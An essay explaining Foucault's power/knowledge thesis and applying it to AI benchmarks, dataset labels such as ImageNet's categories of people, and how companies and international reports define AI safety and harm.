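# Foucault's power/knowledge and who defines AI categories, benchmarks and harms

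## What Foucault meant by power/knowledge

Michel Foucault (1926–1984) was a French philosopher and historian who wrote about asylums, hospitals, prisons and sexuality, and who taught at the Collège de France until his death. His best-known thesis, power/knowledge, is that power relations produce knowledge about people, and that this knowledge sustains and extends power. Scholars of artificial intelligence cite him because AI developers also classify and grade. They label people in their data and rank their systems on benchmarks, which are datasets with scoring rules and are much like the school examinations Foucault described. Whoever sets a benchmark helps decide what counts as a good result, and Foucault provides terms for asking how they came to be in that position.

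### The thesis

*Discipline and Punish* (1975; English translation 1977) opens with two documents. The first describes the 1757 execution of a man who had tried to kill the king of France. The executioners dismembered him in public and burned what was left. The second, from eighty years later, is a timetable for young prisoners in Paris, with drum-rolls, dressing in silence, nine hours of work and two of lessons. Foucault granted that some of the reform was real, but he thought the usual account, that punishment had simply become more humane, left out the experts. Under the new system, judges wanted to know about the offender as well as the offence, including whether he was dangerous, whether anyone could correct him, and whether a hospital would do it better than a cell. Psychiatrists, doctors and educators came into the courts and prisons to answer these questions. In doing so, they built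 up a body of knowledge about criminals that they could hardly have built without prisoners to study and sentences to advise on.

He drew from this the general claim that "power and knowledge directly imply one another". Wherever some people direct the conduct of others, a field of knowledge about those others also develops, and such knowledge always presupposes power relations and creates new ones. He was rejecting the idea that people understand things clearly only when power is absent.

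Foucault held that, at least in the study of human beings, the aim of knowing is inseparable from the aim of controlling. This thesis is easy to confuse with the slogan "knowledge is power", usually credited to Francis Bacon. The entry *Michel Foucault* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2003) describes the Baconian view as an engineer's model, in which knowledge is a tool of power but the two exist independently. For example, someone can learn how steel behaves without ever building a bridge.

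In a 1981 review of a collection of Foucault's interviews for The New York Review of Books, the philosopher Ian Hacking explained that Foucault wanted to rethink what power and knowledge are, rather than take both as already defined and look for a link between them. Hacking therefore rejected two "bad short answers" to the question of how they are related, that the powerful use knowledge for their own ends and that a new body of knowledge creates a new class of powerful people. His example is Pierre Rivière, a Frenchman who killed his mother, sister and brother. At Rivière's trial in 1835, many experts argued over whether he was mad and, if so, what kind of madman he was. The category they chose would decide what the state did with him, and the existence of those categories mattered more to his fate than the facts of the killings.

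"Knowledge" in power/knowledge therefore has a special sense, for which Foucault used the French word *savoir*. Hacking explains that *savoir* was Foucault's term for the framework underneath particular beliefs and theories, something like a set of rules that determine which sentences can count as true or false in a field at all. Foucault used another French word for knowledge, *connaissance*, for the beliefs and theories themselves, which experts revise all the time. His related term "discourse" means the shared rules and practices that determine what people can say on a subject and whom they treat as an authority.

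### The examination, step by step

Foucault (1977) gave most of the detail of the thesis in *The means of correct training*, a chapter of *Discipline and Punish* that draws on French schools, barracks and hospitals of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. He used "examination" to mean a procedure for observing people, judging them against a norm and recording the result, all of which happen in a school.

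In Foucault's account, power/knowledge begins with watching people. At the École Militaire, a training school for officers, pupils slept in cells along a corridor with officers lodged among them, and each cell had a window onto the corridor. In the dining-room, inspectors sat at tables on a low platform so that they could see everyone eat. Batencour, a writer on teaching, proposed that parish schools too crowded for one teacher to oversee should use their best pupils as "observers", who would write down who had left the bench, talked or come without a rosary.

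The next step is to judge people against a norm. A norm gives everybody a position, whereas a law only divides acts into permitted and forbidden. The norm may be a minimum to reach, an average to keep up with or an ideal to approach, and in each case the teacher can measure how far a child falls short, even one who has broken no rule. Inability itself counted as an offence. In the Christian Brothers' schools, a pupil who had failed three examinations for the next grade sat in full view on the bench of the "ignorant". At the École Militaire, pupils ranked "very good" wore a silver epaulette, the "good" wore red silk and silver, the "mediocre" red wool and the "bad" brown wool, and for a time a "shameful" class wore sackcloth. A pupil's class determined which punishments he could receive, and he moved up or down as new reports came in. Foucault called this normalization, meaning control by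 measuring people against a standard and correcting those who fall short.

The Brothers wanted tests every day of the week, with spelling on the first, arithmetic on the second, and catechism and handwriting on the third, plus a monthly test to select pupils for the inspector. The École des Ponts et Chaussées, which trained engineers, held sixteen tests a year. A guild apprentice, by contrast, had faced one major test at the end, which certified a skill he already had. Teachers also learned about their pupils from constant testing, and Foucault dated the beginnings of a science of teaching to these schools.

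The school recorded all of this in registers, which tracked each child's habits and progress in piety, catechism and letters. The file makes the pupil what Foucault calls a "case", someone an expert can describe, compare with others, and then train, correct or exclude on the basis of that description. With enough files, a clerk can calculate averages, and an administrator can use them to set norms. The school then judges next year's pupils by a standard derived from the records of earlier ones. That standard is a fact about children whom a school was already drilling, ranking and correcting, though it looks like a plain fact about children in general.

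Hospitals changed in the same way. Physicians had once made irregular, hasty inspections and had little part in running the hospital. In 1661 the Hôtel-Dieu in Paris asked for a daily visit. Eighteenth-century rules set the time of the visit and required it to last at least two hours, and in 1771 the hospital took on a resident doctor. Physicians gained influence at the expense of the religious staff, and an institution that had been little more than a poorhouse became a place where doctors trained, kept records and compared diseases. Foucault acknowledged that this advanced medicine, and he argued that doctors gained their knowledge through the same rounds and registers that put patients under their authority.

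### Regimes of truth

Foucault moved from single institutions to whole societies in *Truth and Power*, an interview with Alessandro Fontana and Pasquale Pasquino that appeared in English in *Power/Knowledge* (1980). He said that every society has a "regime of truth", which consists of the kinds of discourse it accepts as true, the mechanisms for telling true statements from false ones, the techniques it respects for finding the truth, and the status of the people whose job is to say what is true.

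In a criminal court, for example, the judge will hear a psychiatrist on the mental state of the accused, but not an astrologer. There are rules for challenging the psychiatrist's testimony, the clinical interview and the case file are accepted as methods, and people listen to the psychiatrist largely because of their medical post. These conditions determine whether the court will consider a diagnosis as a candidate for truth, but they don't make the diagnosis false.

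Foucault thought that truth in Western societies takes the form of scientific discourse, and that industry and government constantly demand it. He thought a few large institutions have most of the control over its production, and listed the university, the army, writing and the media. He described the relation between truth and power as circular, because systems of power produce and sustain truth, and truth has effects of power that extend it.

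Foucault used "truth" here to mean the rules by which a society separates the true from the false and attaches power to the true. He said expressly that he did not mean the truths that people discover and come to accept. His remark in the same interview that "truth is already power" is therefore about procedures and the force a statement gains by passing them, as when a diagnosis allows a hospital to lock someone up. It does not mean that the strong decide what is true. He also called the whole scheme a hypothesis and offered his closing propositions as suggestions for others to test.

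Foucault studied such regimes using what he called genealogy, a term he took from Nietzsche. A genealogy is a history showing that something people now take as natural or necessary arose from contingent events and struggles. His earlier books had compared ways of thinking in different periods. He argued, for instance, that within twenty-five or thirty years around the end of the eighteenth century, doctors changed their whole way of seeing and describing disease, along with many of their beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such a comparison cannot explain why the change happened. Foucault used genealogy to look for the causes, which he expected to be mundane and often inglorious.

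Foucault's histories need to be read with some caution. Hacking, an admirer, reported that scholars found the facts far more complex than Foucault's account, and that Foucault's habit of generalizing from French examples to all of Europe led to mistakes.

### Three points that are easy to miss

Foucault insisted that power produces things as well as forbidding them. In *Truth and Power* he asked whether anyone would obey power if it were only repressive. His example was the eighteenth-century campaign against masturbation in children. Manuals discussed the subject endlessly rather than silencing it, and taught parents to watch for it, which made "children's sexuality" a topic with its own experts. Foucault admitted that his own first major book, on madness, had relied on a purely repressive idea of power, as though psychiatry had merely silenced a madness that already existed. A critic of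 a classification therefore needs to show what it brings into being as well as what it leaves out or suppresses.

Power in Foucault's sense has aims but need not have an author or a centre. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michel Foucault* illustrates this with the prison. Guards, politicians and inmates don't want prisons to produce a class of habitual criminals, but their combined actions have that effect, and reformers who promise to fix the failure help to keep the institution going. When an interviewer asked Foucault whether anybody starts this process, he answered, as Hacking retells it, that people invent particular tactics for particular needs, such as changing the cells to stop prisoners hanging themselves, and that nobody knows what the tactics will add up to. Committees that devise a new census category likewise don't know what their decisions will add up to.

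This fits poorly with the question "who decides?", which is the question most people bring to disputes over classification. Foucault would not have rejected that question, since his own definition of a regime of truth includes the standing of those who say what is true. Nor did he think that everyone gains equally; Hacking reads him as holding that the bourgeoisie had done best out of the modern arrangement. But on Foucault's terms, a list of the people who chose a standard, with their employers and motives, is at most the start of an analysis. A full analysis also has to explain why their choice took hold and why others, including many who lose by it, keep it in place.

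Third, Foucault drew his evidence from a limited range of knowledge. He deliberately began with psychiatry. In *Truth and Power*, he said that asking how theoretical physics or organic chemistry is tied to political and economic structures might be "excessively complicated". The question was easier to answer for psychiatry, a "dubious" science closely tied to institutions and demands for social order. Medicine came somewhere between, with a much more solid scientific basis than psychiatry but also deep roots in society. He did not declare physics exempt, and in the same interview he discussed atomic scientists as a new kind of political figure. But his evidence comes from the sciences that study, sort and treat human beings, so anyone who applies the thesis to another field has to supply evidence for that field.

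### The objections and the replies

The best-known objection concerns Foucault's refusal to say what makes one form of power worse than another, even though his histories read as indictments and he campaigned for prisoners' rights. In *Foucault on Modern Power*, the American philosopher Nancy Fraser (1981) credited him with "empirical insights" but charged him with "normative confusions". She argued that suspending the question of whether a power is legitimate let him see how it operates, but left him with nothing to appeal to when he wanted people to resist it. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas called the work "cryptonormative", meaning that it relies on values it never declares, and judged its criticism to be arbitrary partisanship.

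The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor criticized Foucault's concept of power in *Foucault on freedom and truth*, an essay from the 1980s. He argued that analyses like Foucault's, by offering a critique, imply some good that people have failed to realize or that has been repressed. For Taylor, power involves an imposition on someone's purposes. Lifting the imposition is therefore a gain in freedom, and if the power works by disguise, seeing through the disguise is a gain in truth. On this view, it is incoherent to talk of power while rejecting both freedom and truth.

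Freyenhagen (2026), in *A minimum of domination*, bases his defence of Foucault on an interview from January 1984, five months before Foucault died. In it, Foucault describes power relations as the ways in which people try to determine one another's behaviour. He says that no society can do without them, and that exercising power in an open game, where the roles could be reversed, is not an evil. Domination, by contrast, occurs when the relation becomes fixed, so that the same side always has the upper hand and the other has almost no room to act. The aim, he says, is to play these games "with a minimum of domination". His example of domination is marriage in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. A wife had some power, since she could deceive her husband, get money out of him or refuse him sex, but nothing she did could reverse the situation.

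That gives Fraser and Habermas a declared value and a way to grade arrangements against each other. Freyenhagen places the relation between a professor and a student in the middle of the scale. It is formal and unequal, but the student can contest a mark, have someone else reassess the work, or complain. So the examination, Foucault's own central case, need not be domination, and how bad it is depends a good deal on what examinees can do about the result.

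The reply also answers half of Taylor's objection. Foucault said in 1984 that power relations exist only between people who are free to some degree, and that someone wholly at another's disposal is no longer in a power relation. *The Subject and Power* had already described power as a relation that may at any moment turn into open confrontation. Freedom is thus part of what Foucault meant by power, and *Revising Foucault* (Koopman, 2010) argues that Habermas was wrong to read him as simply opposing the two.

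Foucault never equated knowledge with power. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that, for Foucault, the two always come together and neither is the prior cause of the other. In a 1983 interview with Gérard Raulet, he laughed off the formula "knowledge is power", saying that if the two were identical, he would have had no relation between them to study. A doctor may need authority over a patient to learn something, and what the doctor learns may still be correct.

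These replies are not conclusive. Foucault drew the distinction between power and domination late and was not consistent about it. In 1983 he wondered whether it was "something of a verbal one". Freyenhagen concedes that the texts do not settle whether domination is a separate category or the far end of a continuum, and prefers the continuum because it makes Foucault's position more coherent. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, Foucault consistently avoided any overt stance on right and wrong. Even on Freyenhagen's more sympathetic reading, the continuum is hard to use because it measures more than one thing. Some relations are easy to leave but very hard to change from inside, as Freyenhagen suggests of many marriages today. Nothing in Foucault's work establishes whether this is better or worse than a relation that is hard to leave but easy to change.

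Foucault also does not argue that domination is bad. Freyenhagen thinks it is a mistake to ask him to, because the demand for foundations assumes a picture of philosophy that Foucault was trying to unsettle, and because intellectuals who tell others what to do set themselves up as another authority. This is a fair account of why Foucault offered no such argument, but it will not persuade readers who think a particular hierarchy is fixed for good reason, and they are the readers a critic most needs to persuade.

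Foucault's account leaves a wider gap on the question of truth. If power and knowledge are distinct, a diagnosis or an exam result can be accurate, but the distinction doesn't help us find out whether a particular one is. Foucault deliberately asked instead how statements come to have the effects of truth. Finding out whether a statement is accurate requires some way of checking it, and he offers no way to rank methods of checking by how well they establish the facts. Two people could accept his whole history of the school examination and still disagree about whether the marks measured what the pupils knew.

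## How labels and benchmarks decide what counts

Like a school examination, a benchmark has questions, an answer key and a scale for ranking the results. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives the example of MNIST, in which a model has to identify handwritten digits in small images. People rarely disagree about whether an image shows a 7, so the answer key causes little trouble. Researchers test models for reasoning, bias and toxicity in much the same way, but someone has to make many more decisions about these qualities before anyone can compute a score.

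### From a quality to a ranking

Benchmark designers first name the quality they want to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models, the systems behind chatbots. They found that 78.2% of the papers defined the quality being tested, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. One of their examples is "harmlessness", which teams can define differently while each reports its own number under that name. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure.

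The makers then collect examples. In 12.3% of the benchmarks they used only data that happened to be available, and in another 27.0% they used some. Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger with AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its setters choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score doesn't show that a model can cope with awkward ones.

The makers then choose the ground truth, the answers or labels they treat as correct. For a mathematics question this may be a published solution, but for many qualities it is somebody's judgement. RealToxicityPrompts, for example, gives a language model the beginning of a sentence and checks whether the model continues with something hateful or abusive. Perspective API, a classifier that Google developed for moderating online comments, does the checking by scoring how likely readers are to find the text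 rude or disrespectful. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) reports that Perspective has become the accepted standard for toxicity despite its known biases, and that larger suites of tests now include it. A developer who wants a less "toxic" model can train it until the scores fall, but if the classifier wrongly treats a dialect as rude, the model will learn to avoid that dialect. Perspective is due to close soon, after which nobody outside Google will be able to score a new model on the same scale.

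The metric turns the answers into a number. If a benchmark has several parts, someone has to decide how much each part counts. Campolo (2025) notes in *State-of-the-Art* that GLUE, an influential test of language understanding, takes a plain average of its nine tasks, and he calls this choice somewhat arbitrary. Two invented models show how much can depend on this choice.

| | First subtest | Second subtest | Equal weights | Second counts double |
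|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 60 | 75 | 70 |
| Model B | 70 | 75 | 72.5 | 73.3 |

Whoever sets the weights can decide the winner, even though every score in the table is true. B leads when the second subtest carries more than four-sevenths of the total weight. If A had done better on both subtests, no weighting could have put B ahead. But large benchmarks combine dozens of tasks, and strong models usually rank in a different order on some of them. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt compares the problem to an election. Voting theory offers no perfect way to merge many rankings into one, and adding a few weak models to a popular benchmark can change the order at the top.

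Whoever runs the test makes further choices. Guha, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *There is no free benchmark* that Google once prompted its Gemini model in a non-standard way on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and announced that Gemini had beaten OpenAI's GPT-4. GPT-4 scored higher when researchers tested both models under the same conditions. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous answers, undisclosed rules let a few favoured companies test many variants in private and publish only the best.

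A high ranking brings citations, downloads and public trust, according to Branford and Kraft, and the law is starting to add to these rewards. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) expect benchmarks to help companies show that high-risk systems are accurate and robust enough for the European Union's AI Act. They also expect regulators to use benchmarks in deciding which general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk", a status that brings heavier duties.

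Gaps in the well-known tests could then matter legally. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies that the Act's Code of Practice tells developers to assess. On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions concerned hallucination, in which a model presents false information as fact. None concerned self-replication or evading human oversight. The six benchmarks did not include specialized tests, such as the biosecurity ones that OpenAI and Anthropic report, so the finding does not cover everything developers check.

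Practitioners who choose models describe benchmarks as less influential. *More than Marketing?* (2024), a study of how practitioners use benchmarks, found that a low score could stop them from deploying a model, but a high score did not guarantee that they would deploy it. Many in product and policy work found the public benchmarks insufficient and ran their own tests.

### ImageNet's categories of people

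The best-known dispute over labels for people concerns ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million pictures that researchers started at Princeton in the 2000s. They took its categories from WordNet, a database of English words, and paid online workers to match pictures to them. ImageNet had 2,832 categories for people. In *Excavating AI* (2019), the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen pointed out that these included "kleptomaniac", "hypocrite" and "loser". A picture of a stranger can't show that they steal compulsively, but Crawford and Paglen argued that the dataset treats such traits as being as visible as an apple, and so turns a guess about someone's character into ground truth.

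The ImageNet team had already begun its own review. In September 2019 it announced that it had judged 1,593 of the categories for people offensive or sensitive and would remove them, along with about 600,000 pictures. It later found that a picture could reliably show only 158 of the remaining 1,239. By the team's own count, the critics were right about most of the categories. These labels had little effect on which models won, because the competition that made ImageNet famous used 1,000 categories and only three were for people (baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver). The other labels mattered to anyone who trained a system on the full collection. The people in the pictures had no say in the labelling or the removal.

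Ian Hacking spent much of his later career studying how such labels affect the people they describe. In *Making Up People* (1986) and later essays, he argued that people, unlike quarks, can learn how others have classified them and change in response. Multiple personality was a rare diagnosis until the 1970s. As doctors and the media publicized it, thousands of patients came to understand and present themselves in its terms, and the experts then had to revise their description of the condition. Hacking called this feedback a "looping effect".

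ImageNet mostly lacked the loop Hacking describes, in which people change in response to how they are classified. Someone whose holiday photograph was labelled "loser" would never have known, and could have responded only if a system trained on the label had treated them differently. Hacking's argument applies more directly to the people who build models, since they know their models' benchmark scores and can change what they do in response.

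### Who is examined

Benchmarks rank models, but the rankings matter to the researchers who built them. Campolo argues that these researchers are the ones being examined, and that benchmarking disciplines them. He begins with a 1969 letter by John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Labs, who accused the engineers working on speech recognition of relying on "glamor" and "deceit" and discouraged further funding. The field needed a way to regain trust. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, DARPA, the US defence research agency, provided one in the late 1980s by setting concrete problems, publishing data for them and scoring each team's system on examples it had not seen.

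Researchers at first found it infantilizing for their funders to grade them. The linguist Mark Liberman, whose recollections Campolo draws on, noticed that they soon began to test themselves every time they changed a model. He compared this cycle to gambling and called it "addictive". Foucault similarly argued in *Discipline and Punish* that people who know someone may be watching begin to police themselves. The grading also fits his claim that power produces things, because it created a new kind of researcher and, by most accounts, faster progress.

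Campolo reaches this conclusion from other sources, chiefly the historians of science Thomas Kuhn and Theodore Porter. His phrase "normalizing research" adapts Kuhn's "normal science", in which scientists solve puzzles within a framework they don't question. He means that researchers who disagree about what intelligence is can still agree on whose score is higher, and so set the disagreement aside. Foucault uses "normalization" in a different sense. Campolo offers his account as a hypothesis, and the striking part rests largely on one participant's memory.

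*AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) uses Foucault's vocabulary, calling its history of benchmarking a "genealogy" and a "history of the present". It begins with Bill Highleyman of Bell Labs, who in the early 1960s helped collect letters and digits handwritten by 50 people and offered to mail copies to anyone who paid for reproduction and postage. He warned that the data made an "unintended, incomplete" standard and that a proper one would need more thought. Other laboratories used the data anyway, and it was immediately useful for checking reported results. One method had a reported accuracy of 78.4%, but when Highleyman and a colleague tested it on the shared data, its accuracy was 19.6%.

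Datasets still become benchmarks haphazardly. A team picks one because it is available, and if the team's paper is widely cited, later teams have to report results on the same data to show that they have improved on that work. Nobody has to choose the dataset as the standard. This is power as Foucault understood it, operating without anyone directing it, and it helps explain why researchers keep using a dataset whose faults they know.

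### Who sets the examinations

Some institutions have far more influence than others. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch and colleagues (2021) found that datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the dataset use they studied. Orr and Kang report that the same study found that over 70% of the benchmark datasets in prominent computer vision papers came from other domains. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (2025) counts 424 institutions that contribute to benchmarks and attributes nearly half of all influence to the top three, measured by the impact of the benchmarks they helped to write. Model production is less concentrated, with the most prolific producer accounting for about 17% of models.

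Companies now write many of the tests on which they compete. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the 231 benchmarks that eleven developers mentioned when announcing 139 models during 2025. Industry employed 43.9% of the benchmarks' authors, and universities employed 39.0%. For benchmarks published in 2025, the industry share was 49.3%. OpenAI promoted its models with ten benchmarks it had made itself.

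The same data show a limit to the comparison with a school. Developers can choose which results to announce, whereas a pupil at the École Militaire could not choose which marks to wear on his shoulder. Of the benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one company's announcements. Developers also choose what a result means. LiveCodeBench describes itself as a test of programming, yet only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. Others listed it under "reasoning", and xAI moved it from "coding" to "cost-efficient intelligence". Foucault's norm has force because it is the same for everyone. These announcements often share no common norm, and developers have power because they decide what the public will compare.

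Branford and Kraft draw a moral conclusion from such facts, basing their argument on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young rather than Foucault. Young held that injustice can arise from ordinary practices that each participant could defend. She sorted oppression into five kinds, and Branford and Kraft find four of them in benchmarking. Smaller laboratories, for instance, cannot afford to compete for the prestige of a top score. Young's theory, like Foucault's, doesn't require anyone to have acted badly, but Young also says openly what is wrong with the result, which Fraser found missing in Foucault. Branford and Kraft also describe a case in which particular people chose badly. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark made by the research organization Epoch AI. OpenAI and Epoch AI kept the funding secret until OpenAI announced a model that did well on the benchmark,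 and they had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the questions.

### Correcting the examiner

In his essay, Hardt concedes almost all of the critics' points, including the biased data, the exploited annotators and the advantage to large companies, but argues that benchmarks worked anyway. Models' accuracy figures rarely carry over from one dataset to another, but their rankings do. Researchers built a dataset, ImageNot, from noisy web data and made it as unlike ImageNet as they could apart from its size. When they trained the main models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. If a ranking only reflected the preferences of whoever chose the pictures, choosing different pictures should have changed it. Hardt adds that this stability does not extend to the many-task benchmarks used for language models, where the weighting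 problem arises.

Researchers can also find and repair poor construct validity without Foucault. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and reasoned that two tests that measure the same quality should rank the models alike. Tests that shared a safety label, such as "bias" or "refusal", often did not. They also examined BBQ, often the only bias test that companies report for a new model. One of its questions says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that picks John may be biased, or it may reason badly. Accuracy on BBQ tracked scores on reasoning tests more closely than scores on other bias tests. Weak agreement does not prove that a test is bad, since "bias" may cover several distinct things. But anyone can now use a technique that psychologists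 devised in the 1950s to check whether a label fits.

Answer keys can be wrong too. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues asked physicists to recheck answers on six physics benchmarks. On the three that drew on public exercises, the physicists looked at questions on which every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. The question, the key or the grader was at fault in 148 of 152 cases. One automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6P/18. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from experts, the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after correction, partly because the auditors dropped flawed questions. These physics benchmarks understated the model's ability, contrary to Branford and Kraft's suspicion that benchmarks make AI look more capable than it is.

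*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research problems that physicists had contributed with solutions. Astra at first appeared to have failed several of them. When the organizers went back to the experts, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions, and in every such case Astra's answer was right. Its final score was 49 out of 50. AI has also solved open problems that had no answer key, including the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. An examiner's authority could not have produced these results, and in the physics cases it did not stop wrong solutions from being corrected.

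Even after researchers find an error in a benchmark, someone who will act on it has to learn of it. FutureHouse, a research organization, reported in July 2025 that published literature directly contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Baack and colleagues found mentions of that benchmark in company announcements, and more than 60% of them came after FutureHouse's report.

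Calculation also leaves people to choose the questions. Chandra and colleagues observe that physicists broadly share a sense of which problems are interesting, which current AI agents seem to lack. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a more explicit choice, in which Epoch AI's collection of benchmarks prioritizes economically valuable tasks. An ability that nobody pays for therefore counts for less in that collection, however accurately it is measured.

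Benchmarks differ in how much they depend on value judgments, much as Foucault's contrast between physics and psychiatry would suggest. An expert can recalculate a physics answer and find that the answer key is wrong without first agreeing with anyone about values. Researchers can also test Perspective's toxicity scores by asking readers what they find rude, but they have to decide which readers to ask.

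## Who defines "safety" and "harm"

When researchers choose which readers to ask whether a text is rude, they are deciding whose harm counts. Companies and governments make the same kind of decision on a larger scale when they define AI "safety".

Racial discrimination shows the effect of such a definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated a "frontier safety framework" in 2025, a plan for managing the risks of more capable models. These frameworks mostly cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of human control over AI. For each danger the company sets a threshold, and a model that reaches it triggers extra safeguards or a delay. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, reports that most frameworks have no trigger for discrimination. A company may still test for it,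 and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, includes evaluations of bias. But under a typical framework, a model that served Black job applicants much worse than white ones could be released on schedule. Silva names two exceptions. NVIDIA sends "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an ethics committee for mandatory review, and Cohere's framework covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use.

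Silva argues that companies build the tests their frameworks call for, and that these tests then influence which research gets funded and published. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) add that the boundaries of a field affect whom politicians consult as experts. Both claims are plausible, though neither paper measures the effect on funding or political advice.

### Two lists of harms

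A risk taxonomy is a list that sorts the possible harms of AI into named kinds. The *International AI Safety Report* has the most official one. Governments commissioned the report after a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and more than 30 countries and international bodies nominated experts to advise on it. The 2026 edition has three categories:

- Malicious use covers scams and other crimes that use AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
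- Malfunctions covers unreliable systems and loss of control, in which AI operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.
- Systemic risks come from widespread use, and the report discusses jobs and people's ability to make their own choices. (The European Union's AI Act uses the same term for a model's risk of large-scale harm.)

In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022) gave people who build AI products a list of five kinds of harm. A system can represent a group as inferior, distribute resources unfairly, work worse for some people than for others, help one person to harass another, or damage society more broadly.

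A speech recognizer that makes more mistakes with some accents clearly causes what Shelby and colleagues call quality-of-service harm. The international report has no category for this harm. Bengio and colleagues mention that current systems do worse in languages that are rare in their training data, but they do so in a chapter on capabilities, as a limitation that developers are working on. Loss of control is in the international report but has no obvious place on Shelby and colleagues' list, because they define harms as "adverse lived experiences" and nobody has lived through such a disaster yet.

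Both teams acknowledge that they made choices. Bengio and colleagues write in a footnote that their scope is narrower than in 2025, when the report also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. They wanted to focus on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, where evidence is most limited, and to complement a United Nations panel with a broader scope. Shelby and colleagues warn that any taxonomy draws attention to some issues over others. They built theirs from 172 sources, mostly computing research, and where terms overlapped they usually kept the one researchers cited most. Their search terms included "allocative harm" and "representational harm", so two of the five categories were almost certain to appear.

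Shalaleh Rismani, the second author of the Shelby paper, is also a core writer of the 2026 international report, so it would be a mistake to read the two lists as the work of hostile camps. The AI ethics list came largely from inside the industry, since eight of its eleven authors worked at Google.

### What three companies say about safety

The fullest study of how companies use the word "safety" is *What is Safety?* by De, Lima and Zou (2026). They chose OpenAI, Google and Anthropic because of their chatbots' market share, and dropped Microsoft because most of its documents addressed other businesses. They then searched each company's website for seven words: harm, responsibility, trust, safety, transparency, accountability and mitigation. They took the top 25 results for each company and filtered them for relevance, which gave 75 documents by July 2025. Of these, 38 were updates such as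 blog posts on policy changes, 28 were opinion or perspective pieces, and nine were help pages or research.

De and colleagues used critical discourse analysis, which examines how texts establish authority and make particular arrangements seem normal. They followed Siegfried Jäger and Florentine Maier's version, which draws on Foucault, but took their concept of authority from the sociologist Max Weber. One author drafted codes, such as "Developer Responsibility" and "Enforcement Limitations", from a sample of the documents. A second author helped refine them, and both coded further samples independently before the first author coded the whole collection.

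De and colleagues' main finding is that the companies spread responsibility widely but leave accountability vague. The researchers define accountability as the obligation to explain and justify harm that has actually happened. Google placed developers at the front line against bad actors, asked governments and civil society for guidance, and expected users not to overtrust AI systems. OpenAI asked policymakers and AI providers to work together, and Anthropic invited researchers and other companies to collaborate. The researchers found much less about who would face consequences when someone got hurt. Google advised governments to be cautious about new liability rules, which might "place unfair blame, stifle innovation, or even reduce safety". Anthropic wanted regulation to be "as surgical as possible".

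The companies also described safety as work they could never finish before release. OpenAI wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab" and presented gradual release as a way to learn from real use. This may well be true, but it also means that the public takes part in the test, and that a harm after release can count as a lesson rather than a failure. Anthropic compared its evaluations to radiation monitoring at nuclear power stations and flight tests for new aircraft, industries where outside regulators can shut a plant or ground a plane.

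The study has limits, several of which its authors state. They read only public texts from three large firms, and they do not claim that their interpretation generalizes. Internal documents might assign accountability precisely. Companies are unlikely to accept liability in a blog post, and contracts and courts may settle what the post leaves open. The sample also depended on how Google's search engine ranked results, and Google was one of the companies studied.

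A harder problem is that almost any statement can count as evidence for the same conclusion under this method. Google wrote that for some contentious uses of AI, "to delegate such decisions to companies would be undemocratic". De and colleagues read this as Google reinforcing its authority over everything else, because it treated those uses as exceptions. That reading may be right, but if claiming authority and disclaiming it both count as building authority, it is hard to see what a company could write that would count against the thesis. The finding about accountability is stronger, because anyone can check the 75 documents for a passage specifying who is accountable for what.

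### Too narrow or too broad

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the working definition of AI safety is too narrow. They propose that research belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI, whatever their size. They write that many researchers would agree if asked, but in practice often treat safety as a matter of future catastrophes or as a branch of engineering. Both descriptions exclude much of the field's core work. Studies of how to make current models resist attacks have no special connection to catastrophe, and arguments about whether intelligent agents would seek power aren't engineering. Small and large harms can also have the same cause. A language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in its training data.

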